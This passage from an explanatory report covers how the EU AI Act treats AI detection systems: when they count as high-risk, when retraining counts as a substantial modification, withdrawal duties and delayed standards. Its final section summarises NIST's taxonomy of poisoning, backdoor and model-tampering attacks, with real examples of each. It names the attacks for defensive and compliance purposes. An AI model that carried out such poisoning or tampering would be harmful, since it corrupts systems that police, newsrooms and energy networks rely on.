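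| Software looks for child sexual abuse material online, without assessing it as evidence | Not as a tool for evaluating evidence |
| Software watches an energy network solely for cyberattacks | Not as a safety component |

The example about tests comes from the list of high-risk uses in Limante's *AI in Education* (2026). The others come from two European Commission pages of official examples, *Law Enforcement* and *Critical Infrastructure*. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared as a draft in May, so some of these interpretations may change. A detector that falls outside one category can still fall within another. For instance, the building firm's hard-hat detector could be high-risk if the firm used it to monitor and evaluate individual workers.

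The same weights can therefore be high-risk for one customer and not for another. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, whoever modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its provider, the party with most of the legal duties. This could apply to a company that fine-tunes a newsroom's deepfake detector for police evidence.

None of the Article 15 duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the table and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities, including police detectors, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without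 such a change.

A retrained detector may count as a different system in law. Under the original Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the rules. The European Commission's *Article 43* includes an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider planned and documented the changes at the first assessment. An operator who retrains every month should therefore describe in advance where the data comes from, what may change and which release test each version must pass. The July regulation amended Article 43, so the operator needs to check the current wording before relying on this exception.

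Withdrawal will also become a legal duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think a high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and notify the authorities. An operator without records of dataset versions and clones would struggle to comply.

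### Standards and NIST's list of attacks

Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into specific ones, and a company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. But the standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on how providers manage quality. The others for high-risk systems were still in development.

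Operators can describe the attacks using *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as voluntary guidance in March 2025. It distinguishes poisoning that ruins a model's overall performance, as the dictionary attack did to SpamBayes, from targeted poisoning, such as the TikTok clones. Backdoor poisoning and direct tampering with a model have their own categories. NIST also classifies attackers by what they control, including the training data, its labels and the model. Operators can use these categories to note which defence covers which attack on each upload page, but the taxonomy doesn't set a maximum poison rate or a minimum size for a release test.
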